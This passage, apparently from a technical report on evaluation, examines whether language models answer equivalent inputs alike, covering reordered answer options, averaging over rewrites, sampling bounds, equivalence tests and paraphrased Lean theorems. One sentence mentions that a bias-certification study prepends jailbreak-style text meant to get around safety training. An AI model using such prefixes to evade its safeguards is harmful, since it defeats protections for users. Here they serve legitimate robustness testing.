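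A rotation by 30 degrees is a series of tiny rotations. If the derivative is zero at every image along the way, the output is the same at the end as at the start. Gruver and colleagues prove this for any family of transformations in which every member can be reached by a continuous path. In practice they compute the derivative on a sample of images, 100 in one analysis, so the method covers all small rotations of those images but not images outside the sample.

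Text is made of discrete tokens, so a tester cannot change it by arbitrarily small amounts. There is no text a hundredth of the way from "paracetamol" to "acetaminophen", and no arbitrarily small change to the order of four options. A tester with access to the model's internals could blend the vectors that represent the two words and differentiate the output along the path between them. But the blended vectors correspond to no text, so the declared equivalence does not cover them, and the model's answer could change partway along the path and change back by the end. The tester therefore has to run the model on the actual rewrites.

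### Enumerating the orders of answer options

The options in a multiple-choice question usually have few enough possible orders to list in full. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and a yes-or-no question has two. A program can generate them all, and nobody has to judge whether each order preserves the question's meaning once someone has removed questions with options such as "all of the above" or "both A and C".

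The tester again has to compare the options themselves, not their letters. In the earlier question about the capital of Australia, each of the four cities stands at A in six of the 24 orders, and two opposite models would produce these results:

| Over all 24 orders | Model that always answers A | Model that always chooses Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Letters given | A 24 times | A, B, C and D 6 times each |
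| Cities chosen | Each city 6 times | Canberra 24 times |
| Pairs of orders with different letters | 0 of 276 | 216 of 276 |
| Pairs of orders with different cities | 216 of 276 | 0 of 276 |

In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 school science questions, each with its options in 16 random orders, and took a majority vote over the answers. The vote was correct on 94.6% of the questions when they first mapped each answer letter back to the option it stood for, but on only 24.4%, about what guessing would achieve, when they counted the raw letters.

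Researchers first documented the effect of option order on models that are now old. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (first released in 2023), Chujie Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to the same letter and measured how far accuracy changed. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), they explained that a preference for certain letters was a main cause, and that position also had effects, which varied by model and task. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values that reviews this literature, cites another early study, by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, in which reordering caused losses of 13% to 75%. Reordering alone cannot separate the effect of letter from that of position, because an option that moves from second to third place also changes from B to C.

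Small models still change their answers often when the options are reordered. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models 1,200 questions with the options in eight orders: the four rotations of the original order and the four rotations of its reverse. They took the letter with the highest probability as the answer, which ruled out random sampling as a cause of the changes. The chosen option changed at least once on 77% of the questions for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 55% for the one with 1.7 billion. Comparing orders two at a time gives lower figures, 42% and 28%, because a question where one order out of eight gives a different answer counts fully in the first measure but disagrees in only a quarter of the pairs. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many orders were used.

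Many studies use only the four rotations of the options, which put every option at every letter once. Ok and colleagues point out that the flip rate over the rotations is a lower bound on the rate over all 24 orders. A question can get the same answer in all four rotations and a different one in one of the other 20 orders.

Ok and colleagues also show why a general score for "option bias" does not measure whether a model treats reordered questions the same. One common score is the standard deviation of the shares of answers given to each letter. When every option appears equally often at every letter, this score is exactly the flip rate (the share of questions on which the answer changes with the order of the options) multiplied by the same standard deviation computed only on the questions that flip. Suppose one model flips on 40% of questions, and on those it answers A 40% of the time and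 B, C and D 20% each. Another model flips on only 8%, but on those it always answers A. Both models score 0.035, although the first flips on five times as many questions.

Across 41 openly available models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models less often flipped, or changed their answer when the options were reordered (Spearman correlation −0.95). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that flips on a question must answer it wrong in at least one order. A model with accuracy A over the K rotations can therefore flip on at most K(1 − A) of the questions. At 98% accuracy with four options, that limit is 8%. But the correlation also held where the limit had no effect, and flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities.

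Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They moved the correct answer to A, B, C and D in turn. For some of the models they tested, the table gives the gap in percentage points between accuracy at the model's best and worst positions. None of these figures comes from a model's extended thinking mode.

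| Model | English, direct answer | English, five worked examples | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce the effect, and that models in thinking mode are nearly immune. GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is a reason not to extend the English results to other languages. These gaps are only lower bounds on the flip rate. A model that chose the same option in every order would have the same accuracy at every position, so a gap of 20.8 points means that the model changed its answer on at least 20.8% of the questions. The flip rate can be high even when the gap is small, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on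 others.

A model's strong preference for an option position may also go undetected when the model knows the answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the four options of legal exam questions but not the questions. It chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 7.7%. Moving the correct answer from A to D raised its accuracy from 12% to 65%. A test of option order should therefore include questions the model finds hard.

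### What averaging over the class guarantees

A developer can make any model invariant by running it on every member of the class and averaging the results. If G is the set of rewrites, the averaged system is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ ρ(g)⁻¹ f(g·x), summed over all g in G

where ρ(g)⁻¹ maps the letters back to the options. If a user submits the question in another order, the sum runs over the same 24 texts in a different sequence and comes out the same. This proves exact invariance, provided that the model returns the same probabilities each time it receives the same text. A majority vote over sampled answers does not meet that condition, and small rounding differences can still decide a near-tie.

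One example from Khan and colleagues is a question about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. A version of the smaller Qwen3 model with weights rounded to four bits chose the answer at A in all four rotations, so it was right once. The preference for A helped each answer once, so averaging the four sets of probabilities cancelled it out. "Flashlights and extra batteries" then came first with 0.38, ahead of 0.24 for the next answer.

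The guarantee covers only the orders included in the average. Averaging over four rotations makes the result invariant to rotation but not to reversal. Khan and colleagues compared the average over the four original rotations with the average over the four reversed ones, with the models at full precision. The answers differed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

For large classes nobody can run every member. Tahmasebi and Weber prove how well a random subset S approximates the full average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error relative to the model's original variation across the class is at most

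(8/3) √(log(|G|/δ) / |S|)

This is a root-mean-square error over all the starting versions, so the error for an individual version can be larger. Twelve options have 479,001,600 possible orders, and with δ = 0.05, about 650 random orders guarantee a relative error of at most one half. For four options, the formula gives no useful guarantee until |S| reaches 44, which is more than the 24 orders needed to test them all. The formula covers the worst case, but in the experiments the error was close to 1/√|S|, or about a quarter for 16 rewrites.

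Running the original text any number of times cannot replace running its rewrites. Tahmasebi and Weber prove this by constructing two models that behave identically on the original text but differently on its rewrites, so that averaging over all the equivalent texts leads to a different answer for each model. In an experiment, Qwen2.5-7B counted the connections in networks of 24 points. The researchers rewrote each network's description by renumbering the points and reordering the list of connections. A vote over 64 answers to the original text was correct 89% of the time, while a vote over one answer to each of 64 rewrites was correct 99.5% of the time.

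Averaging makes the treatment equal, but it doesn't always improve the answers. When the same researchers asked whether small networks contained a loop, every model they tested tended to answer "yes" however the network was written, and voting over rewrites made this error more frequent. Ok and colleagues examined a method that needs less computation, combining each order with its reverse. It removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that grade texts on a five-point scale. In 8 of 12 comparisons, averaging over ten balanced orders of the scale brought the grades detectably closer to human ones than ten runs in the same order did. This improvement occurred mainly in the models with the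 strongest position bias.

Karim and Chlon (2026) point out in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* that averaging probabilities is guaranteed never to give a worse log loss than the mean log loss of the individual predictions. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If two orders give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which is lower than that mean but still much worse than the loss from the better order alone. The guarantee doesn't hold for outputs that are directions in space, such as embeddings scaled to length one, because opposite directions can cancel out.

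### Invariance built into the system

A developer can avoid averaging by removing the order of the options before the final computation. The simplest way is to sort the options alphabetically before the model sees them. All 24 orders then become the same text, so any deterministic model gives them the same answer, and only one run is needed. But the model may do badly on the order that sorting produces. In the network experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 38% of randomly chosen rewrites, while a vote over 16 rewrites was right on 92% of the networks.

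*Set-LLM* (2025) changes the model itself and proves that the output is then exactly the same for every order of the items in a set. A language model combines information from different tokens through attention, which by itself ignores order. Order enters through position encodings, which mark each token's place in the text, and through the causal mask, which keeps each token from drawing on later ones. *Set-LLM* replaces both with versions that treat the items of a set alike while keeping the order of words within each item, and reports no loss of performance.

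Such a proof covers every input, including untested questions, which no sample can do. It holds for a particular kind of rewrite, here reordering items that the developer has marked as a set. Set-LLM could still respond differently to a paraphrase or another applicant's name. If the options are lettered by position, reordering also changes the text of the items, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can still cause small differences between orders.

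### What a sample without failures shows

Most declared equivalences allow neither full enumeration nor a proof, so the tester has to draw a sample. Suppose the office draws 300 independent pairs of equivalent cases and sees no flips. If the true probability of a flip is p, the probability of seeing none in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

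(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 sampled pairs show no flips, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate is 0.99%. A higher flip rate would have produced at least one flip in more than 95% of such samples. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 pairs without a flip. If it sees 3 flips in 300 pairs, the upper limit is about 2.6%.

The limit applies only to the distribution from which the office drew the pairs. If a surname always reverses the verdict but comes up once in 1,000 draws, a sample of 300 misses it 74% of the time. The average flip rate is only 0.1%, but everyone with that surname gets a different verdict. An equal-treatment law protects each of them, so the office should sample separately for the groups it cares about and test rare names on purpose. The pairs must also be independent. Three hundred versions of Maria Keller's case test that one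 case thoroughly but provide almost no evidence about how often other cases flip.

Some researchers call bounds of this kind certificates. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, requires the tester to specify the distribution of prompts, the property to check, the number of samples and the confidence level. In one example, a program randomly draws a drug from a medical database, then a disease it treats and another for which it is unsafe. The model must choose the drug that fits this description from four options in random order. The specifications in Lumos use 50, 200 or 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. Some use the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact interval calculated in the same way as the zero-failure bound but with the 5% error probability split equally between the two sides. With no failures, its lower limit for the success rate is 92.9% after 50 samples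 and 99.6% after 1,000.

In this example the certificate bounds the probability of a correct answer when questions and orders are drawn at random. To certify equal treatment, the tester would have to draw two orders for each question and count the pairs that get the same answer. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues apply certification to sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They place randomly drawn text in front of each set, such as a string of random tokens or a variation on a known method for getting around a model's safety training. The certificate bounds the probability that the model's responses to the set are unbiased. Like the office's limit, it holds only for that set and that distribution of added text.

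### Testing for sameness instead of a difference

A conventional statistical test assumes that the rewrite has no effect and measures the evidence against that assumption. The tests in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) take symmetry as the assumption. A small p-value is evidence against invariance. A large one may mean that the model is invariant, or that the sample was too small or the results too variable to show a difference. A tester who treats a large p-value as success could therefore pass any model by running only five cases.

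Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is too large and asks for evidence that it is not. The tester first sets a tolerance δ and then runs two one-sided tests on the difference Δ between the results for the original and the rewritten inputs:

- Test 1 tries to reject Δ ≤ −δ.
- Test 2 tries to reject Δ ≥ δ.

The tester concludes that Δ lies between −δ and δ only if both tests reject at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for Δ fits inside the tolerance. A small or noisy sample gives a wide interval, which leads to a failed check.

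In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) used this method on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. He shuffled the options once and set a tolerance of 2 percentage points in accuracy. The table compares GPT-5, from 2025, with two much smaller models that their developer trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The confidence intervals are calculated from Ku's counts.

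| | GPT-5 | R1 Distill 7B | R1 Distill Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original order | 98.8% | 56.7% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy, shuffled order | 98.7% | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| Right only in the original order | 3 | 150 | 130 |
| Right only in the shuffled order | 2 | 158 | 129 |
| p-value for a difference | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% interval for the change, in points | −0.5 to 0.3 | −2.0 to 3.6 | −2.6 to 2.5 |

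None of the three models shows a significant difference, but only GPT-5 passes the equivalence test. The intervals for the small models extend beyond 2 points in at least one direction, so the true change could be larger than the tolerance.

Even a pass would show only that overall accuracy stayed the same. The Llama model's accuracy changed by 0.1 points, yet 259 questions, a quarter of the total, went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Ku attributes these changes to randomness, because about as many went one way as the other. His separate experiment with repeated runs supports this, since the same model gave the same answer all five times on only 45% of the questions, even though nothing changed between runs. But he doesn't report how many questions switch between right and wrong across two runs in the original order, so we can't tell whether shuffling caused more of them to switch.

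*Maya a1* (2026) shows the same gap between averages and individual items. It tested models on a question with twelve options, using 24 random orders for each of 270 items. For one model, a statistical test found no detectable effect of the correct answer's position (p = 0.573), but the model's answer changed with the order on 10.7% of the items.

To test equal treatment, the tester should apply the equivalence test to the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate after a rewrite minus the rate in a plain rerun. Only an increase counts against the model, so of the two one-sided tests, only the one for the upper limit is needed. Suppose that among 1,000 cases the benefits assistant flips on 22 after a change of name and on 20 in a rerun, with no case in both groups. The excess is 0.2 percentage points, and its 95% upper limit is about 1.3 points, so the assistant passes at a tolerance of 2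 points but not at 1. With the same rates in 4,000 cases, the upper limit would be about 0.7 points, and the assistant would pass at either tolerance.

### Chains of small differences and constant answers

A tester who compares each rewrite only with the one before it can miss a large difference. Suppose the probability of ELIGIBLE is 0.95 for the original text, and five successive rewrites lower it to 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. Every step is within a tolerance of 0.1, but the last version differs from the original by 0.5 and gets the opposite verdict. The tester should therefore compare every rewrite with the same original. If all of them are within 0.1 of it, no two can be more than 0.2 apart in total variation. If the office wants the probabilities for any two applicants with equivalent cases to be within 0.1 of each other, it has to measure the gap between the highest and lowest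 probability in the class.

A function that gives every input the same answer also passes the equivalence test, and its invariance is easy to prove. Sensitivity controls detect such a function, but a single control is not enough. An assistant that used only income would correctly reject Maria Keller if she earned €1,700 a month, but would wrongly approve her if she had €50,000 in savings. Each fact in the rule needs its own control, ideally with values just on either side of the limit, such as savings of €9,900 and €10,100.

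The same risk arises when a developer changes a model to make it more consistent, because making it less responsive also reduces flips. To guard against this, Karim and Chlon accept a change only if the confidence interval for the difference between equivalent versions shows a definite fall and the interval for task performance excludes a loss greater than a small ε fixed in advance.

### When the best predictor treats equivalent inputs alike

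If the correct answer really is the same throughout an equivalence class, a model gives up nothing by being constant on it. More precisely, let Y be the correct answer to an input X, and suppose that

P(Y | X = g·x) = P(Y | X = x)

for every input x and every rewrite g. Then there is a predictor with the lowest possible expected loss that gives the same output for all members of each class. The reason is that the best output for x depends only on the probabilities of the possible correct answers given x. If these are the same for g·x, the same output is best for both. With log loss the best output is the distribution P(Y | X = x) itself, so the optimal predictor has to be constant on each class wherever inputs actually occur.

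The condition fails if one version of an input contains more information than another. Karim and Chlon prove that a predictor treating several versions alike can do no better than the best possible predictor for the least informative version. Suppose the office declares a full case equivalent to a short summary that omits the applicant's savings, and the summary leaves the chance of eligibility at one half. The full case settles the verdict, so the best possible log loss is 0 from the full case and log 2, or 0.69, from the summary. A predictor that must give both texts the same output cannot have a loss below 0.69 on either. Karim and Chlon rejected one of their own proposed equivalences, between two camera views of the same scene, because one view was much more useful for predicting what would happen next.

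Whether two versions carry the same information can depend on the rest of the input. A robot's target position and the movement needed to reach it are interchangeable only if the current position is known. In one check, Karim and Chlon reconstructed one form from the other almost perfectly with the robot's current state (R² = 0.996), but much less well without it (R² = 0.757). Similarly, "three months after the first application" is equivalent to a date only if the case also gives the date of the first application. A tester therefore has to check whether the whole inputs are equivalent, not the phrases that differ.

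The condition also depends on where the inputs come from. If the correct answer is at C in 40% of an exam's questions, the letter carries information, and the most accurate predictor for that exam favours C. As Karim and Chlon observe, a training objective does not distinguish a notation from a fact, so the model will use either if it helps to predict the answer. Shuffling the options at random removes the information and restores the condition.

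For applicants' names, shuffling may not be possible. If past officials approved people with some names more often than equally eligible people with others, the most accurate predictor of their decisions would use the name. The theorem supports invariance only if Y is the verdict the eligibility rule requires, not the one officials gave. An office that trains or scores its assistant on past decisions may find that equal treatment lowers measured accuracy, though the law still requires it.

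## Tests with rewrites whose equivalence can be checked formally

In mathematics and programming, equivalence has an exact definition, and a computer can often check whether it holds. Two mathematical statements are equivalent if each follows from the other, and two programs are equivalent if they behave the same way on every input. If a model treats the two versions in a checked pair differently, the reason can't be that the rewrite changed the meaning.

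### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, which many mathematicians use, is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The user writes a theorem as a list of assumptions and a goal, then gives commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the assumptions or the goal, and Lean reports an error if the rules of logic do not allow the change. The proof is complete when no goals remain. To show that two statements are equivalent, a tester must prove that each implies the other.

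Proving that √x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ √x are equivalent takes one step in Lean, because Lean defines a ≥ b as b ≤ a. The English questions may still not match the formal statements, because conventions can differ. School textbooks usually leave the square root of a negative number undefined among the real numbers, while Lean sets it to 0, so "√x ≥ 0 for every real x" is true in Lean and arguably false in a classroom. Both orders of the comparison still need the same answer under either convention.

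Fewer equivalences can be formally proved for ordinary prose. The benefits office could write its eligibility rule in Lean and prove that the order of the three conditions makes no difference, but it could not prove that a freely reworded case contains the same facts, because English has no complete formal definition of meaning.

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* that equivalence is largely undecidable even for programs and logical formulas, so no procedure gives the right answer for every pair. Testers therefore start from one statement or program and apply rules that preserve its meaning. Every pair produced this way is equivalent, but testers miss equivalent pairs that their rules do not connect.

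### Rewording true theorems

*FormInv* tests whether models still recognise a true theorem when its wording changes. The researchers chose 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that Lean has checked. GPT-4o wrote one paraphrase of each theorem for every family of rewrites that applied to it. The table lists the eight families and, for each, the average error rate of four chat models on the first 50 theorems.

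| Family | Example or description | How the researchers checked the paraphrases | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | Synonyms | Algebra software where possible, and people read a 20% sample | 5.3% |
| Quantifiers | Words such as "every" and "any" | Same | 4.0% |
| Active or passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | Same | 5.2% |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | Algebra software or fixed templates | 4.0% |
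| Connectives | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | Same | 22.2% |
| Order of comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | Same | 8.3% |
| Definitions | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | An expert reads every item | 8.7% |
| Mathematical vocabulary | The same fact in the terms of another field | Same | 7.3% |

The full set has 760 items: 103 original statements and 657 paraphrases. Lean has checked the originals but not the paraphrases. The researchers also wrote 18 Lean proofs about representative rewrites, some showing that a rewrite preserves the meaning and others that a particular paraphrase is false. The truth of the original theorems is therefore more certain than the equivalence of any one pair.

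Nine models, released between 2024 and early 2026, answered TRUE or FALSE to each item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered TRUE when asked whether √x ≥ 0 for every real x, but FALSE when asked whether 0 ≤ √x. These answers contradict each other under any convention for square roots of negative numbers.

The researchers suggest that Sonnet relies on which expression comes first, and they contrast its 16.7% error rate on this family with GPT-4o's 0%. But the family is small, and on all 103 theorems Sonnet's rate was 8.3%, or two of 24 items. Two errors are enough to prove that Sonnet breaks the equivalence, but too few to show a general weakness with reversed comparisons.

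### Separating consistency from accuracy

The simplest measure of consistency in *FormInv* is the share of theorems on which a model answers every version correctly. On the first 50 theorems, it ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, although accuracy on individual items differed by only about 10 percentage points. Much of the difference in consistency arises because one wrong answer makes the whole theorem count as a failure. If a model gets 95% of paraphrases right and its errors are independent, it answers all six paraphrases of a theorem correctly with probability 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. At 90% accuracy the probability is 53.1%, so a 5-point drop in accuracy lowers consistency by about 20 points.

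To test how much of the spread in consistency between models could come from differences in accuracy alone, the researchers shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all items 10,000 times and recalculated its consistency each time. The shuffled data gave a spread of 40.3 points, compared with 32 points in the real data, so differences in accuracy are enough to explain the whole spread. Consistency was about 9 points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, because a model that failed one version of a theorem was more likely to fail its other versions too.

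A second measure, the conditional inconsistency rate, is the share of theorems a model answers correctly in the original wording but wrongly in at least one paraphrase. For the fairest comparison, the researchers used the 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording. The rate ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 (2 theorems) to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (18 theorems).

This measure stops a model from looking inconsistent merely because it does not know a theorem. It only partly removes the compounding of errors, contrary to the researchers' claim, because a single flip in any version is enough to count, as with reordered options. A model that got 5% of the paraphrases wrong independently would have a conditional rate of 26.5%. A tester should also report the share of individual paraphrases that cause a flip, which does not grow with the number of paraphrases.

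On the full set, every model answered 84 original theorems correctly, and the conditional rate ranged from 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.7% for Haiku. The researchers call this set independent, but it contains the first 50 theorems. If the earlier results carried over unchanged, DeepSeek V3 flipped on 6 of the 41 new theorems and Haiku on 17, so the gap appears there too.

A model can also get the original question right by luck. A model that answered at random would get half the originals right and then appear to flip on most of them. The researchers therefore asked six of the models each question eight times at temperature 0.7. They called a flip systematic if the model got the paraphrase right in no more than a quarter of the runs. For Haiku, 35.4% of the theorems counted as known had a systematic flip, and 37.5% had a flip of any kind. For Sonnet, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Randomness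 explains only about 2 percentage points of either model's overall flip rate.

The next table combines these results with a small pilot in which eight models judged 25 false statements. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, answered each question in the main test only once, so some of their flips may be due to chance.

| Model | Accuracy | Right on every version | Flips on known theorems | False statements accepted |
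|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | 4.0% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 80% | 8.2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% | 8.5% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 78% | 10.6% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% | 10.6% | 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 78% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | 35.4% | 8% |

Haiku's 95% interval, 22.9% to 50.0%, overlaps DeepSeek R1's, which reaches 30.6%, and lies above those of all the other models. This overlap contradicts the researchers' statement that Haiku's interval is separate from every other model's. The researchers are right that about 50 theorems are too few to rank the models in the middle.

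### False siblings as sensitivity controls

All the theorems in the main test are true, so a model that always answered TRUE would get a perfect score. To rule this out, the researchers wrote a false version of each of the first 50 theorems by changing one detail. They dropped an assumption, widened the range of numbers, moved a boundary by one, or reversed an implication that holds in only one direction. Every false version has a counterexample, and a computer verified 17 of the counterexamples. Including paraphrases, the control set had 316 true and 350 false items.

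The researchers ran this set on two models. Averaging each model's accuracy on true and false items gave 93.2% for Sonnet and 89.3% for Haiku, while a model that always answers TRUE would score 50%. Rewording made both models reject a true theorem more often than it made them accept a false one. Of the true theorems each model first accepted, at least one rewording led Sonnet to reject 12.8% and Haiku 39.6%. Of the false siblings each model first rejected, at least one rewording led Sonnet to accept 6.7% and Haiku 14.6%.

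The difference may partly reflect which model wrote the paraphrases, since Claude reworded the false siblings and GPT-4o reworded the true theorems. The researchers argue that this split rules out an effect of the writer, but it could equally create one if Claude's paraphrases were clearer or easier for Claude models to read.

The evidence has a larger gap for DeepSeek V3, the most consistent model in the main test. In the pilot, it accepted 8 of the 25 false statements, the worst result of the eight models. The 25 statements were five plainly false claims, such as "every integer of at least 2 is prime", each worded in five ways. The larger control set did not include DeepSeek V3. Five claims are too few to establish a bias towards TRUE, but the pilot result casts doubt on the model's 4.7% as a measure of invariance.

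### Finding faulty paraphrases

When a paraphrase changes the meaning, a careful model should change its answer, but the test will count this as an error. One theorem in *FormInv* states that if a number divides both m and n, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o paraphrased this as saying that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The test therefore penalized models for correctly answering FALSE.

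Two people checked 15 paraphrases from the connectives family and found this kind of error in 7 of them. Removing those 7 lowered the family's error rate from 22.2% to about 11%, so about half of the models' apparent weakness came from faulty paraphrases. The items were hard for people to judge too. Before discussing their differences, the two checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47) on the 30 items they checked in all.

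The researchers also propose a way to find faulty paraphrases without knowing in advance which ones are correct. They run several models and flag any paraphrase that most of them (six of nine, or three of four) fail after passing the original. This method flagged all seven faulty items in the connectives family. On known faulty paraphrases, each model gave the correct answer about 87.5% of the time. If the models made their mistakes independently, at least six of nine would expose a faulty paraphrase 98% of the time.

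The researchers acknowledge that models do not make their mistakes independently. If most models share a weakness, the method will flag a correct paraphrase. Deleting that paraphrase would remove the kind of failure the test is meant to find. The tester should therefore have each flagged item checked by a person or a proof, and delete it only if the check finds an error.

The researchers applied the method to MathCheck, a published benchmark of school mathematics problems, using four models. It flagged 4 of 129 groups. In one of them, the paraphrase changed "0.5 hours" to "30 minutes", and all four models answered 2,100 instead of 35. Since 2,100 minutes are 35 hours, the error was in how the test compared the answers. In another group, the new wording led three models to answer with the wrong quantity.

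Removing the four groups changed the models' ranking. The table gives the number of groups each model got fully right, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | All 129 groups | Without the 4 flagged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (1st) | 123 of 125 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (2nd) | 119 of 125 (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (3rd) | 121 of 125 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (4th) | 120 of 125 (3rd) |

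The models were initially only one group apart, so a few faulty items could reorder them. GPT-4o fell because it had given the expected answer on three of the flagged groups. *FormInv* concludes that the faulty items had inflated its score. But a model that understands a clumsy paraphrase better than its rivals would lose its lead in the same way, because the method removes only items that most models fail. The paper's explanation covers only two of the four groups, so the case for the new ranking is incomplete.

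The method can miss a faulty paraphrase if models still give the answer the test expects. The researchers read 40 of the MathCheck groups and found four other errors or ambiguities that the method had missed. In the original version of one problem, Alex's weight was 2 less than 4 times Grace's, or 498. The paraphrase, read literally, gives 998, but the models still answered 498. They may have inferred the intended meaning or overlooked the exact wording. The same limit appeared in a trial with ten paraphrases that the researchers wrote themselves. The method flagged all eight errors that changed the correct answer and missed the one that left it unchanged.

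### Proof steps that cannot be undone

The faulty "exactly when" paraphrases treat a one-way implication as two-way. Olejniczak and colleagues study the same distinction in Lean, where a tactic may discard information. Suppose a theorem assumes x > 1, and a tactic weakens this to x > 0. Any proof that needs only x > 0 also proves the original theorem, because every number above 1 is above 0. But the original theorem can be true when the new one is false. For example, "if x > 1, then x² > x" is true, but "if x > 0, then x² > x" is false for x = 0.5.

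Such steps cannot be undone, so they do not form a group. Olejniczak and colleagues use a category instead. Its objects are theorem statements, and an arrow from T to T′ is a sequence of tactics that turns T into T′. Arrows can be chained, and each statement has an arrow to itself that changes nothing, but there may be no arrow back from T′ to T. Two statements are equivalent only if there are arrows in both directions. This rules out x > 1 and x > 0 as a test pair, however similar they look.

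The researchers test models that write a complete Lean proof from the text of a theorem. Let p(t | T) be the probability that a model writes the sequence of tactics t when it receives the theorem T. Its success probability is

s(T) = Σ p(t | T), summed over all t that prove T

A model has success invariance if s(T) = s(T′) for all equivalent T and T′. The model may write different proofs for T and T′, and often must, because Lean rejects some proofs when n + 1 becomes 1 + n, even though the expressions are equal. Lean checks whether each proof is valid, so this test doesn't need to measure how much the outputs differ in wording.

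Proof equivariance is a stricter property that concerns the proofs themselves. If a tactic t turns T into T′, then putting t in front of any proof of T′ gives a proof of T. An equivariant model that has started its proof of T with t continues with the same probabilities as if it had received T′. Models that choose one tactic at a time from Lean's current assumptions and goals have this property automatically, because the assumptions and goals after t are the same as those of T′. The property is no longer guaranteed if the models also search through alternatives on a limited budget.

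### Results with two-way certificates

To measure success invariance, Olejniczak and colleagues built miniF2F-rw from the 488 problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 rewrites of each problem and renamed the variables in a fifth of them. The researchers kept a rewrite only if they had Lean proofs that it and the original implied each other. They also removed by hand any rewrites that made a problem needlessly complicated or much simpler, which left about 5,700 statements.

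The usual score for such models is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for a single theorem is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The table gives this chance for k = 8, as a percentage averaged over all problems. For each rewritten problem, the model made all its attempts on one randomly chosen rewrite.

| Model | Validation half, original | Validation half, rewritten | Test half, original | Test half, rewritten |
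|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with reasoning | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with reasoning | 81.1 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B with reasoning | 73.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 66.5 |

Every model did worse on the rewrites. For most models, the drop was larger on the validation half, which the researchers attribute to developers using those problems to choose between model versions. Reasoning before the proof mostly reduced the drop but did not remove it.

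Success on individual theorems can vary much more than these averages. In separate experiments with rewrites generated during the test, DeepSeek-Prover failed all 64 attempts on some original problems but succeeded in all 16 attempts on an equivalent version. A large k also hides differences in s. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of a proof in eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 83.2%, but with 64 attempts it stays above 99.99%. A test of invariance should therefore compare s directly or use a small k.

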